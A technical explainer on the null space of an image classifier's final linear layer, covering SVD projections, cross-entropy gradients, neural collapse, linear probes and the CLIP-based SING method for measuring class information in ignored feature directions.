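# Class Information in the Null Space of a Classifier's Final Layer

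## Features, logits and the directions a classifier ignores

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks. In most of these, many layers turn the picture into a long vector of numbers, and a final linear layer turns that vector into a score for each label. ImageNet-1k, a standard dataset for training and comparing such networks, has 1,000 labels, such as porcupine, jellyfish and sports car.

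The last layer often has fewer outputs than inputs, in which case some changes to its input vector leave every score the same. The algebra allows those changes to carry information about the class, and a network could store the class twice, once where it affects the scores and once where it doesn't. Training might still favor putting the class where it affects the scores, since it rewards the network for getting them right, and leaving only things like background or lighting elsewhere. The question also matters in practice because an input can look nothing like the training images and still get a high score for a familiar class, as Cook, Zare and Gader (2020) pointed out in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*.

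### The linear head and its null space

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes a classifier as two functions in a row, and the same split serves for everything below. The early layers compute the penultimate features f, a vector of m numbers. The final layer, or linear head, holds a matrix W with c rows (one per class) and m columns, plus a bias b of c numbers. Its outputs are the logits:

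ℓ = Wf + b

Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. The network predicts the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability.

The null space of W is the set of all vectors v with Wv = 0. Adding such a vector to the features leaves every logit alone, and the proof takes one line:

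W(f + v) = Wf + Wv = Wf

The bias adds the same b to both sides, so it makes no difference. The size of v doesn't matter either. If v lies in the null space, so does any multiple of v, so even an enormous change in that direction leaves the output unchanged. Cook and colleagues therefore contrast these changes with ordinary adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to an input produces a large change in the output.

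The row space of W is the set of all weighted sums of its rows. It is perpendicular to the null space, and together the two spaces fill the whole feature space. To compute them, people use the singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors any matrix as

W = UΣVᵀ

Here U is a c × c matrix and V an m × m matrix, both with columns of length one at right angles to each other. Σ has the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. From right to left, Vᵀ measures how far f extends along each column of V, Σ multiplies each measurement by the corresponding singular value, and U mixes the results into logits. Columns of V with singular value zero contribute nothing to the logits, and neither do the extra columns that have no singular value because W has more columns than rows.

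The number of non-zero singular values is the rank r. Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Make it SING*, who measure null-space changes with a separate vision-language model, write Vₚ for the first r columns of V and Vₙ for the other m − r. The projectors onto the row space and the null space are then

Πₚ = VₚVₚᵀ and Πₙ = VₙVₙᵀ

Every feature vector splits into two perpendicular pieces, f = Πₚf + Πₙf. The piece Πₙf is the null component. Null removal subtracts it and leaves Πₚf, the shortest feature vector with the same logits as f.

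The literature names the row space inconsistently. Cook and colleagues write the row-space projector as Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W, which equals Πₚ whenever the rows of W are linearly independent, but they call the space it projects onto the column space. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) also uses the term "column space", correctly, because its matrix is the transpose of W. To absorb the bias, *ViM* moves the origin of the feature space to −W†b (in the notation used here), where W† is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that exists for every matrix. This shift lies in the row space, so it doesn't change null components. It absorbs the bias completely only if W maps some feature vector to b.

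### A head with three features

For example, suppose a head has three features and two classes, A and B. W has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the bias is zero. An image of class A has features (2, 1, 3) and an image of class B has features (1, 2, −3). Their logits are (2, 1) and (1, 2), so the head classifies both correctly.

The null space is the third axis. Πₚ keeps the first two numbers, Πₙ keeps the third, and null removal turns (2, 1, 3) into (2, 1, 0). The head gives the third number no weight, but its sign alone identifies the class, positive for A and negative for B. Flipping that sign turns the class A features (2, 1, 3) into (2, 1, −3), which still have logits (2, 1). These vectors form an equivalent pair, two feature vectors that differ only in their null components and so have identical logits.

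### How large the null space is

The null space has m − r dimensions by the rank-nullity theorem. The rank r cannot exceed the number of rows, c, so the null space has at least m − c dimensions.

| Network | Features m | Classes c | Least null dimensions | Share of feature space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 1,000 | 1,048 | 51% |
| DinoViT (1,024-feature version) | 1,024 | 1,000 | 24 | 2.3% |
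| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, while DinoViT and ViT-B/16 are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The bound is zero for ViT-B/16 because its head has more outputs than inputs. If the head's 768 columns are linearly independent, the head has no null space and the logits determine the features.

These counts follow from the layer's shape and hold before any training. The same ResNet-50 with a new ten-class head would have at least 2,038 null dimensions, without any change to the weights in earlier layers. The counts also matter when comparing architectures. A vector in a random direction would have, on average, 51% of its squared length in the null space of the ResNet-50 head and 2.3% in that of the 1,024-feature transformer. So if null removal affects ResNet-50 more, part of the reason may be that it removes more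 of the vector. Real features do not point in random directions, so one has to measure how much of them falls in the null space.

### What counts as an unchanged output

"The output stays the same" can refer to the logits, the probabilities, or the predicted class. These are different conditions, and only feature changes in the null space are guaranteed to leave the logits identical.

Adding the same constant to every logit also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. In the three-feature example, adding (5, 5, 0) to (2, 1, 3) moves the logits from (2, 1) to (7, 6), and the probability of class A stays at 0.73. Adding v to the features leaves the probabilities unchanged whenever Wv is a multiple of the all-ones vector **1**. If **1** lies in the column space of W, meaning that some feature change raises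 all logits equally, then W†**1** is one such direction. In the example it is (1, 1, 0).

Zöngür, Hesse and Roth introduce this softmax-invariant direction in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* without stating the condition. The omission is harmless for a ResNet-50 head with 1,000 independent rows, which can produce any pattern of logits. A 768-feature head can produce only logits in a subspace of at most 768 of the 1,000 dimensions, and that subspace may not contain **1**. If it doesn't, W†**1** gives only the closest possible approximation to an equal rise in all logits, and moving along it may change the probabilities.

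Zöngür and colleagues found that in many trained networks this direction almost coincides with the column of V that has the smallest non-zero singular value, σ. They suspect that training produces the match, because the loss depends only on probabilities, which don't change when every logit shifts by the same amount. If the match were exact, a step of length one in this direction would raise every logit by σ/√c. As σ approaches zero, this increase vanishes, and at zero the direction lies in the null space.

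Wang and colleagues say that information is lost twice between features and probabilities, first because the logits lack the variation in the null space, and then because softmax discards the norm of the logits. The second claim is slightly imprecise. Softmax discards any constant added to all the logits, but it does respond to their scale, since doubling them makes the probabilities more extreme. The difference between any two logits can still be recovered as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

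Keeping the predicted class is a much weaker requirement than keeping the logits unchanged. The features assigned to a given class fill a region bounded by flat surfaces where that class ties with another. From any point inside the region, a short enough step in any direction stays inside. In the example, changing (2, 1, 3) to (2, 1.9, 3) leaves A on top but lowers its probability from 0.73 to 0.52. Checking only the predicted label therefore cannot show that a change lies in the null space, or even near it.

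A confidence score compresses the output in another way. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) consider the largest softmax probability, which many systems use to decide whether to trust a prediction. Near any given feature vector, this probability rises fastest in one direction and, to first order, does not change along the perpendicular directions, which for ViT-B/16 are 767 of the 768. Shin and Kim note that this result is local, since the sensitive direction differs from image to image, and that it holds even for a head that discards nothing. These 767 directions should therefore not be mistaken for a null space of the head.

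### Nearly null directions, and directions of low variance

Computed singular values are rarely exactly zero, so software needs a cut-off. One common rule treats a singular value as zero if it is smaller than the product of the machine precision, the matrix's larger dimension and its largest singular value. For a head with 2,048 columns in 32-bit arithmetic, the cut-off is about 0.00024 of the largest singular value. The numerical rank is the number of singular values above the cut-off. For ResNet-50, the choice of cut-off affects only the 1,000 directions that have a singular value. The other 1,048 are always in the null space because the matrix has 2,048 columns but only 1,000 rows.

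Some researchers use a much higher singular-value threshold and work with an approximate null space, which also includes directions with small but clearly nonzero singular values. If no included singular value exceeds σ, a feature change v within this space moves the logit vector by at most σ times the length of v. Whether that is negligible depends on how much the features vary along these directions. With σ = 0.01, a change of length 0.1 moves the logits by at most 0.001, but a change of length 50 can move them by 0.5, which is enough to flip a close decision.

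Papers differ in how they decide which directions count as ignored. The logit check in *Make it SING* uses feature changes v with Wv ≈ 0 and confirms that the logits hardly move. Zöngür and colleagues, who want a signal for recognising unfamiliar inputs, divide the feature space so that the two parts of the training features have nearly the same average length. This suits their purpose, but the cutoff is unrelated to rounding error, and class information in the resulting subspace may still affect the logits. Finding class information there is therefore weaker evidence about ignored directions than finding it in the exact null space.

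Null directions can also be confused with the low-variance directions found by principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by how much a collection of feature vectors varies along them. Low-variance directions depend on the data, while null directions depend on the head's weights, so the two need not match. In the three-feature example, the null direction is close to the direction of greatest variance. The two images differ by (1, −1, 6), and 95% of the squared length of that difference lies along the third axis, which is null. The sum of the first two features is 3 for both images, so it has no variance, even though the head gives weight to both features.

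Trained networks show the same mismatch. In an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, Zöngür and colleagues found that the softmax-invariant direction lines up with a single column of V, the one with the smallest non-zero singular value. In the PCA basis, it spreads over many high-variance directions and overlaps most with the highest-variance one. So the features vary a lot along a direction that doesn't affect the probabilities.

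For networks with more than 1,500 features, Wang and colleagues keep the 1,000 highest-variance directions, which leaves a residual of 1,048 dimensions in a 2,048-feature network. The null space of a 1,000-class head on that network also has a minimum dimension of 1,048, so the two can be confused. They are different subspaces, and the paper bases a separate score on each.

### Information the head uses, a probe can read, or an outside model detects

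"The null space contains class information" can mean several things, and the evidence for each looks different.

In the strictest sense, a classifier ignores the directions its head does not use. The head computes its logits only from the row-space part of the features, so it does not use class information in the exact null space. No experiment is needed to show this, or to show that null removal cannot change the original head's accuracy, however much class information it removes.

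To test whether a label can be recovered from frozen features, researchers train a new classifier, called a probe, on those features. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) uses linear probes trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss that penalises a low probability for the correct label. Finding the best linear probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The same paper states that these probes measure only how well a linear boundary separates the classes at a given layer. In the three-feature example, a probe on the null component could always be right using only the sign of the third number, but its accuracy would reveal nothing about what the head does.

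Class information that can be read from the null component may be redundant with the logits or add to them. In the example it is redundant, because the difference between the first two features already gives the class. The row-space part and the null component are perpendicular as directions, but they can still be correlated across images, and here they are perfectly correlated. Now add another class A image, with features (1, 1.2, 3). The head labels it B by a narrow margin, but the third feature still indicates A, so the null component contains class information that the logits lack. High probe accuracy on null components alone does not distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them requires testing whether the null component improves class prediction once the logits are known.

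*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) took 16 networks trained with softmax cross-entropy and fitted new linear classifiers for other datasets, once on the penultimate features and once on the logits. The features gave higher accuracy for nearly all networks and datasets. Any linear rule on the logits can be written as a linear rule on the features (weight matrix M on the logits becomes MW on the features), but some linear rules on the features cannot be written as rules on the logits if W has a null space. The result therefore suggests that the features hold information that the logits have lost. However, the labels were those of the new datasets, so the result does not directly concern the classes of the original head. Directions with small singular values may also account for some of the gap, because they affect the logits so weakly that a fitted classifier may fail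 to use them.

The remaining approach uses an outside model, CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pretraining), to interpret a feature vector. CLIP maps images and texts to vectors in a shared space, where the vectors for an image and a fitting description point in similar directions. The angle between the vectors for an image and a phrase such as "an image of a jellyfish" therefore roughly measures how well the phrase fits the image.

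Classifier features are not in CLIP's space, so a researcher has to fit a translator, usually a linear map that predicts an image's CLIP vector from its features. This introduces a choice unrelated to the head. Suppose CLIP gives a single number, +1 for a picture of A and −1 for a picture of B. The weights (1, −1, 0) on the three features predict it exactly for the two original images, and so do the weights (1, −1, 6)/19, which are the smallest that fit. Null removal does not change the translated score under the first set of weights, but under the second it lowers the class A image's score from 1 to about 0.05. The head, the images and the logits are the same in both cases. Yadid and colleagues fit their linear translators by ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so favours the smaller set.

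## What training theory predicts about the null space

The training loss depends on the features only through the logits, so we can use calculus to partly determine whether training puts class information in the null space.

### The gradient that reaches the features

Let p be the vector of softmax probabilities for an image and y its label vector, with a 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If the correct class is k, the cross-entropy loss is

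L = −log pₖ = −ℓₖ + log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The derivative with respect to the logits is p − y. Since ℓ = Wf + b, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the features:

∂L/∂f = Wᵀ(p − y)

This gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of W, so it lies in the row space and has no null component. In the three-feature example, the class A image with features (2, 1, 3) has p = (0.73, 0.27), and its gradient is (−0.27, 0.27, 0). The gradient is zero for the third feature, even though that feature's sign identifies the class. Mean squared error would change the weights in the sum, but the gradient would still be a weighted sum of the rows.

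If gradient descent moved each feature vector directly and W stayed fixed, null components would never change. Theorists often study a similar simplification, the unconstrained features model, which treats features as free variables. Seleznova, Weitzner and colleagues (2023), in *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse*, object that this model ignores how features depend on the input and on the network's weights. That dependence matters here because one weight in the backbone (the layers before the head) can affect several features at once.

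Suppose a single backbone weight θ, currently 1, multiplies the first and third features, so the class A image has features (2θ, 1, 3θ). Raising the first feature lowers the loss, so a gradient step of size 0.1 on this image raises θ to about 1.05, and the features become (2.11, 1, 3.16). The third feature also grows, although the loss has no gradient along it.

In general, a step of size η on image j changes the features of image i, to first order, by

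Δfᵢ = −η Kᵢⱼ Wᵀ(pⱼ − yⱼ)

Kᵢⱼ is an m × m matrix that describes how the two images' features respond to the same backbone weights. If Kᵢⱼ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the change stays in the row space. Seleznova and colleagues assume that it is, with larger multiples for two images of the same class, after seeing roughly this pattern in a small ResNet trained on handwritten digits. Other matrices can turn a row-space vector partly into the null space. ReLU, a common operation that sets negative numbers to zero, tends to produce such matrices because it switches off individual feature coordinates, and the null space rarely lines up with those coordinates.

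Training also updates the head, so a head that gives no weight to a useful feature will start to use it if training continues. The gradient with respect to W is (p − y)fᵀ, which includes the null component of f. Averaged over the two images in the example, the gradient's third column is (−0.81, 0.81). A step of size 0.1 changes the third column of W from (0, 0) to (0.08, −0.08), so the third axis is no longer null.

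### What a settled head implies

The example head was therefore not at rest. To find out what a head at rest looks like, hold the features fixed and suppose that training uses weight decay, which adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖² to the loss, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. At a minimum the gradient with respect to W is zero, which gives

λW = average of (y − p)fᵀ over the training images

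Now multiply both sides on the right by Πₙ, the projector onto the null space. The left side vanishes because WΠₙ = 0, leaving

average of (y − p)(Πₙf)ᵀ = 0

If the bias has no weight decay, setting its gradient to zero makes the average of y − p zero as well, and the equation then implies that prediction errors and null components have zero covariance. This is a derivation, not an experimental finding. Seleznova and colleagues give a related equation for mean squared error without weight decay, in which the head stops changing when the average product of errors and features is zero.

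Adding a linear readout of the null component to the head's present logits therefore cannot lower the training loss. To first order, the change in loss is a weighted sum of the covariances above, which are all zero. Cross-entropy is convex in W when the features are fixed, so larger changes cannot lower the loss either. A new classifier that can also rescale the present logits may still reach a lower loss, because weight decay keeps them smaller than would minimize the training loss.

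Linear class information in the null component is redundant on the training set in this sense, but it can still be present. Suppose the null component is a single number and each of two classes has nine images. For eight images of class A, the number is +1 and the head gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. For the ninth, the number is −1 and the head gives the correct class a probability of 0.2. When each error is multiplied by the null component, the eight small errors add up to 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 and the large one contributes −0.8. Class B mirrors this with the signs reversed. The covariance is therefore zero, yet the sign of the null component identifies the class of 16 of the 18 images, the same 16 that the head already classifies correctly.

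The cancellation works because the null component points to the wrong class on the images with the largest errors. If every image in a class had the same error, nothing could cancel, and the average null component would have to be the same for every class.

The argument fails in several ordinary situations:

- Someone stops training before the head has settled. The covariance can then have any value.
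- The images are new. The average runs over the training images (including any random crops and flips), and it places no constraint on the test set.
- The information is non-linear. If null components are +3 or −3 equally often for class A and always 0 for class B, with errors unrelated to the sign, the covariance is zero but the size of the number gives the class away.

Weight decay also affects the direction that raises all logits equally. The entries of p − y always sum to zero, so the loss gradient never changes the sum of the rows of W. Only weight decay changes that sum, shrinking it towards zero. In a settled head the rows sum to exactly zero, so its rank is at most c − 1, which adds a dimension to the null space whenever c ≤ m. This would explain why Zöngür and colleagues found the softmax-invariant direction at the smallest non-zero singular value in many trained networks.

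### Neural collapse

So far the features have been fixed. When the backbone trains along with the head for long enough, the features often settle into a regular pattern as well. Papyan, Han and Donoho called this neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 networks, covering three convolutional architectures and seven image datasets, and continued well past the point where training error reached practically zero. Four properties emerged:

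- NC1, variability collapse. The features of all training images in class k converge on their mean μₖ.
- NC2, equal spacing. After subtracting the overall mean μ̄, the class means have equal lengths, and every pair has a cosine of −1/(c − 1). For three classes they form 120-degree angles, while for 1,000 classes they are almost perpendicular. This arrangement is known as a simplex equiangular tight frame.
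- NC3, self-duality. Each row of W becomes proportional to the centred mean μₖ − μ̄ of its class, with the same constant for all classes.
- NC4, nearest-mean decisions. The head picks the class whose training mean lies closest to the features.

The same paper proves that NC1 and NC2 imply NC3 and NC4 for certain optimal heads. One of these is the max-margin head, which separates the classes by a required margin with the smallest possible weights. Any part of W outside the span of the centred means would make the weights larger without helping to meet the margin, so the max-margin head has no such part.

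Full collapse makes a sharp prediction about null components. Every training image of class k has features μ̄ + (μₖ − μ̄). By NC3 the second term lies in the row space, so

Πₙf = Πₙμ̄

for every training image of every class. The null component is constant, and a constant carries no information about the class or anything else. It need not be zero, however. Null removal could subtract a long vector from every image, but it would be the same vector each time.

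NC1 alone does not give this result, because it allows each class to have a different null component, which would identify the class perfectly. NC1 together with a settled head is enough, because images with identical features also have identical errors, which makes the cancellation described above impossible. In the three-feature example, with the two images fixed and weight decay switched on, the head settles with rows proportional to (1, −1, 6) and (−1, 1, −6). Both images then have the null component (1.5, 1.5, 0), although their third features still differ.

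### How far real classifiers collapse

The usual measure of NC1 divides the variation within classes by the variation between them. If Σ_within and Σ_between are the two covariance matrices, it is

tr(Σ_within Σ_between†) / c

The pseudoinverse † discards every direction in which the class means do not differ. If NC3 holds, those directions are exactly the null space. A value near zero therefore means that features have converged along the directions the head uses, but null components may still vary from image to image. A measure of total spread is more informative here.

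Small networks collapse clearly on their training data, as measured by NC1, the usual metric. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units. NC1 fell from 1.25 to 0.004 on the MNIST handwritten digits and from 48.1 to 0.0013 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The error in equal spacing fell only by a factor of 2.6 to 5.2. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), a small vision transformer trained on MNIST collapsed less. Its NC1 levelled off between 0.015 and 0.021 and had not fallen below 0.01 after 800 epochs (passes through the training set).

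ImageNet classifiers behave differently. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) measures the ratio of the total spread of a class's features to the length of their mean. The ratio averages about 0.00075 for a ResNet-18 on MNIST and 0.33 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure agrees with measurements by Cui and colleagues from 2024. The ratio covers all directions, including the null space, but doesn't isolate how much of the ImageNet spread lies there. On ImageNet, the head's rows have roughly equal lengths but unequal angles, with larger separations for easy classes.

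The paper attributes incomplete collapse to the difficulty of the task and to two common practices in modern training. Early stopping ends training before collapse can finish, and data augmentation keeps adding variation within classes. The original experiments used no augmentation and trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs with only 600 images per class. A practical reason not to train that long is that it can reduce test accuracy. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, the extra epochs after zero training error lowered ImageNet test accuracy from 65.4% to 64.5% for a ResNet and from 65.0% to 62.4% for a DenseNet, but raised it for a third network.

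Results from fine-tuning are similar. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) had expected collapse to explain why retraining only the head helps on under-represented groups of examples. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on two image datasets and a language model, BERT, on two text datasets, and found no collapse within the standard number of epochs. They concluded that collapse either doesn't happen or happens later. A low training loss can't replace a direct measurement of collapse, because *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves that the loss and the within-class variance converge on different time scales.

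Some heads cannot reach full collapse. *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (Méndez, Confalonieri and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) notes that the theory assumes zero training error, balanced classes and no more classes than features. ViT-B/16 fails the last condition. In the heads the paper studied, which were trained on 21,841 classes, ranking the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes by the cosine between the features and each row of W lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy compared with the full head. This supports part of NC3, since the rows point towards features of their own class. The ranking cannot be used to measure null components, because they do not change it. The same heads also depart from NC2. Their rows have neighbours that match the neighbours of the class names in a text model, whereas in an exact simplex every class is equally far from every other.

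A network that has fully collapsed on its training data may not collapse on test images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) showed that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, does not collapse on its test set, and described settings in which more collapse in training went with worse test performance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, likewise treat collapse as mainly an optimisation phenomenon that often appears only on training data. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, did prove that NC1 and a vanishing test loss occur together in a three-layer network, but only for well-separated data.

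For a typical ImageNet classifier, collapse theory describes a limit that training approaches but does not reach. The theory gives a reason to expect less class information in the null component than in the row space, but not to expect none, especially on test images.

### Do ignored directions keep their random initial features?

Zöngür and colleagues instead argue that the network keeps its behaviour from random initialisation along ignored directions, because the loss has no gradient there. The ignored part of the features would then resemble the output of an untrained network. That output still varies with the image, and similar images tend to get similar vectors, so the ignored part could contain some class information that did not come from training.

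Training may add class information to the null component of the features, even though the gradient derived above has no component in the null space. Suppose the last layer of the backbone is linear, so that f = Vh, where h is the output of the layer before it. The gradient with respect to V is Wᵀ(p − y)hᵀ. If W stays fixed and there is no weight decay, the part of V that feeds the null space, ΠₙV, keeps its random initial values. But the null component is ΠₙVh, and training changes the layers that produce h. The null component is therefore a random readout of trained features, which may contain far more class information than the features of an untrained network.

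Weight decay, by contrast, shrinks ΠₙV at every step, and in this simple model the loss never rebuilds it. If training converged, the null component would be zero for every input, including new ones. Real networks avoid this outcome partly because the head moves during training, ReLU mixes the two spaces, and normalisation layers rescale features that have shrunk. The gradient argument alone is therefore not enough to distinguish between preserved random features, random readouts of trained features, and null components that fade away.

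The main experiments by Zöngür and colleagues don't show whether training added class information to the null space. They test how well ignored directions help to detect unfamiliar inputs, and they include no untrained network for comparison. Random features could also be useful for detecting such inputs. A more direct test would pass the same images through the network with its initial weights, project those features onto the null space of the trained head, and train a probe on the result. If a probe on the trained network's null components did much better than this one, training must have added class information to directions that the final head ignores.

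## How null-space changes are made and measured in CLIP

Yadid and colleagues call their CLIP-based method for finding class information in null components SING (Semantic Interpretation of the Null-space Geometry). They presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026. It has four steps:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of W and build the projector Πₙ onto the null space.
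2. Fit a translator T from the classifier's features to CLIP.
3. Change an image's features f by a null-space vector to get f̃, the other member of an equivalent pair.
4. Translate f and f̃, then measure the angle between the results and the angle each one makes with the CLIP vector of a text prompt.

Steps 1 and 3 are linear algebra and involve no guesswork. What SING can reveal about meaning depends on the translator.

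### Where the translator comes from

Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) showed that a trained linear layer can join the lower part of one network to the upper part of another, a technique called stitching. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) used a similar layer to connect classifiers to CLIP in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Yadid and colleagues cite the workshop version, *Text2Concept*). They passed ImageNet training images through a classifier and through CLIP's image encoder, then fitted an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) that minimised the squared distance between the mapped features and the CLIP vectors. They kept the map affine because a more flexible function could change the meaning of the features.

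The simple map explained more than 60% of the variance in the target features across many pairs of networks. After their features were translated, vision transformers trained without labels could sort images into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy by comparing each image with the category names. Other researchers have since used the same kind of map to explain classifiers in words, for example in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) and *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026).

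The map of Moayeri and colleagues takes the whole feature vector as input, including the null component. Yadid and colleagues are therefore slightly inaccurate when they write that earlier methods of this kind focus on the feature directions that the classifier uses. SING adds a new step, which separates the null component from the part the classifier uses before translating.

### How the fit treats null components

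SING's linear translator comes from ridge regression. Write it as T(f) = Af, where A is a matrix with one row per CLIP dimension. The fit minimises

Σ ‖Af − z‖² + λ‖A‖²

where z is the image's CLIP vector, the sum runs over the training images, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. If F has the feature vectors as columns and Z the CLIP vectors, the solution is

A = ZFᵀ(FFᵀ + λI)⁻¹

This formula does not include W, so the fit gives weight to any feature direction that helps predict the CLIP vectors, whether or not the head uses it. This is why SING can detect content in the null space.

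Fitting the translator in other ways would give different results. Moayeri and colleagues also trained the map to classify ImageNet images directly, using CLIP's text vectors for the class names as a fixed head. This improved accuracy by about 5% on tasks related to ImageNet and lowered it by about 11% on unrelated ones, such as recognising textures and colours. They point out that such a map can lose any information that doesn't help distinguish the chosen classes.

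They also suggested, as future work, fitting the translator without images by finding a matrix A such that CA reproduces W, where the rows of C are the text vectors of the class names. The least-squares solution is A = C†W. Because WΠₙ = 0, this translator sends every null-space change to zero, so SING would measure no effect from null-space changes in any classifier. A non-zero result in SING therefore depends on both the features and the regression used to translate them.

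The effect of null removal can also depend on whether the translation map includes a constant term. Moayeri and colleagues include one, while Yadid and colleagues describe a map for which T(f + v) = T(f) + T(v), which rules it out. However, they fitted the map with scikit-learn's ridge routine, which adds a constant by default, and they do not say in their supplement whether they turned it off. If a network has fully collapsed, all training images share one null component. With a constant term, ridge regression gives that component no weight because it never varies. Without one, the fit can use the component as a substitute for the constant, and null removal then moves every translated feature even though the component carries no information.

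### Null removal and the two scores

Most of SING's measurements use null removal:

f̃ = f − Πₙf

The method then computes two quantities from angles, where the angle between vectors x and y is ∠(x, y) = arccos(x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖)). The image score is the angle between the two translated features:

IS = ∠(T(f), T(f̃))

The attribute score compares both with the text vector t of a prompt, such as "an image of a porcupine":

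AS = ∠(T(f), t) − ∠(T(f̃), t)

A positive AS means that the change brought the translated feature closer to the prompt. If removing the null component gives a negative AS for the correct class, that component had been bringing the feature closer to the class. If it gives a positive AS, the component had been keeping the feature further away. Yadid and colleagues often report the absolute value, which does not distinguish these two cases. Because angles obey the triangle inequality, |AS| cannot exceed IS for any prompt.

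In a simplified example, CLIP has only two dimensions, the translator is T(f) = (f₁ + f₃, f₁ + f₂), and the class A image has features (2, 1, 3). Null removal changes the features to (2, 1, 0), so the translated feature moves from (5, 3) to (2, 3), which gives an IS of 25.3°.

| Prompt | Text vector | Angle before | Angle after | AS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "an image of A" | (1, 0) | 31.0° | 56.3° | −25.3° |
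| "an outdoor photo" | (1, 1) | 14.0° | 11.3° | +2.7° |

Here the null component supported class A, and removing it hardly affected the fit with the outdoor prompt. A large IS can therefore occur with either a large or a small AS. Yadid and colleagues want a classifier to have a high IS and a low AS for the correct class, because its null space would then contain information about things like background and colour but little about the class.

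### The part of the change that every image shares

Null removal subtracts the whole null component, including the part that all images have in common. With μ̄ for the average feature vector, the translated feature moves by

AΠₙf = AΠₙμ̄ + AΠₙ(f − μ̄)

The first term is the same for every image, so it cannot distinguish classes. It can still produce a large IS and change the angle to a class prompt.

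The shared part of real features can be large. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran 5,000 photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned images, through an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 and found an average cosine of 0.56 between pairs of penultimate feature vectors. For vectors scaled to length one, the squared length of the mean equals this average, so 56% of the squared length is common to all images. Their measurement doesn't show how much of that common part lies in the null space.

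Replacing each null component with the average one, f̃ = f − Πₙ(f − μ̄), instead of with zero would avoid the problem. The logits would stay the same, and any remaining movement would come from differences between images. Null removal also gives the translator inputs unlike those it was fitted on, because the null components of real images vary around Πₙμ̄ and none in the fit were exactly zero.

### How large is a degree?

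Yadid and colleagues offer a guide to the scale in their supplement, based on one series of pictures:

| Picture | AS | IS |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0° | 0° |
| 1 | 1.58° | 4.0° |
| 2 | 3.80° | 10.8° |
| 3 | 4.70° | 23.0° |
| 4 | 9.48° | 29.0° |
| 5 | 11.29° | 36.2° |

The supplement describes changes below about 3° in AS and 10° in IS as barely perceptible, and larger ones as clear differences in features such as pose or shape. In the online demo, *SING* (2026), an |AS| above 4° or an IS above 12° counts as substantial leakage of meaning into the null space. Only 1° in AS and 2° in IS separate "barely perceptible" from "substantial". The supplement's guide is also based on a single example, so these thresholds are best treated as rules of thumb.

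When Liang and colleagues ran the 5,000 photographs through CLIP's image encoder, the average cosine between pairs was 0.47, an angle of about 62°, and all the vectors lay in a fairly narrow cone. An IS of 12° is therefore about a fifth of the typical angle between two unrelated photographs, which makes it a larger change than a comparison with a right angle would suggest.

AS needs a different scale in CLIP because image and text vectors lie apart, a separation called the modality gap. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the random initial weights and to CLIP's training loss, which preserves the gap. Later experiments, reviewed in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), cast doubt on the role of the initial weights, but the gap itself is undisputed. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) could tell MS-COCO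 images from captions with 100% accuracy using two of the 512 numbers in a CLIP vector.

The measurements by Liang and colleagues imply that the average angle between an image and a caption is about 81°. The average cosine is 0.47 among images and 0.51 among captions, and the two centres are 0.82 apart, so the average image–caption cosine is (0.47 + 0.51 − 0.82²)/2 ≈ 0.15. Near 81°, an AS of 4° raises the cosine with the prompt by about 0.07. CLIP multiplies cosines by 100 before applying softmax, so this would multiply the odds of that prompt against another by nearly 1,000 if the angle to the other prompt stays the same.

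That condition may well fail, because a change that moves an image vector towards the text region as a whole brings it closer to many prompts at once, and the opposite change moves it away from them all. The AS for the correct class then changes even if the relative fit of different classes does not. To show that class information has changed, one should compare the AS for the correct class with the AS for other class names.

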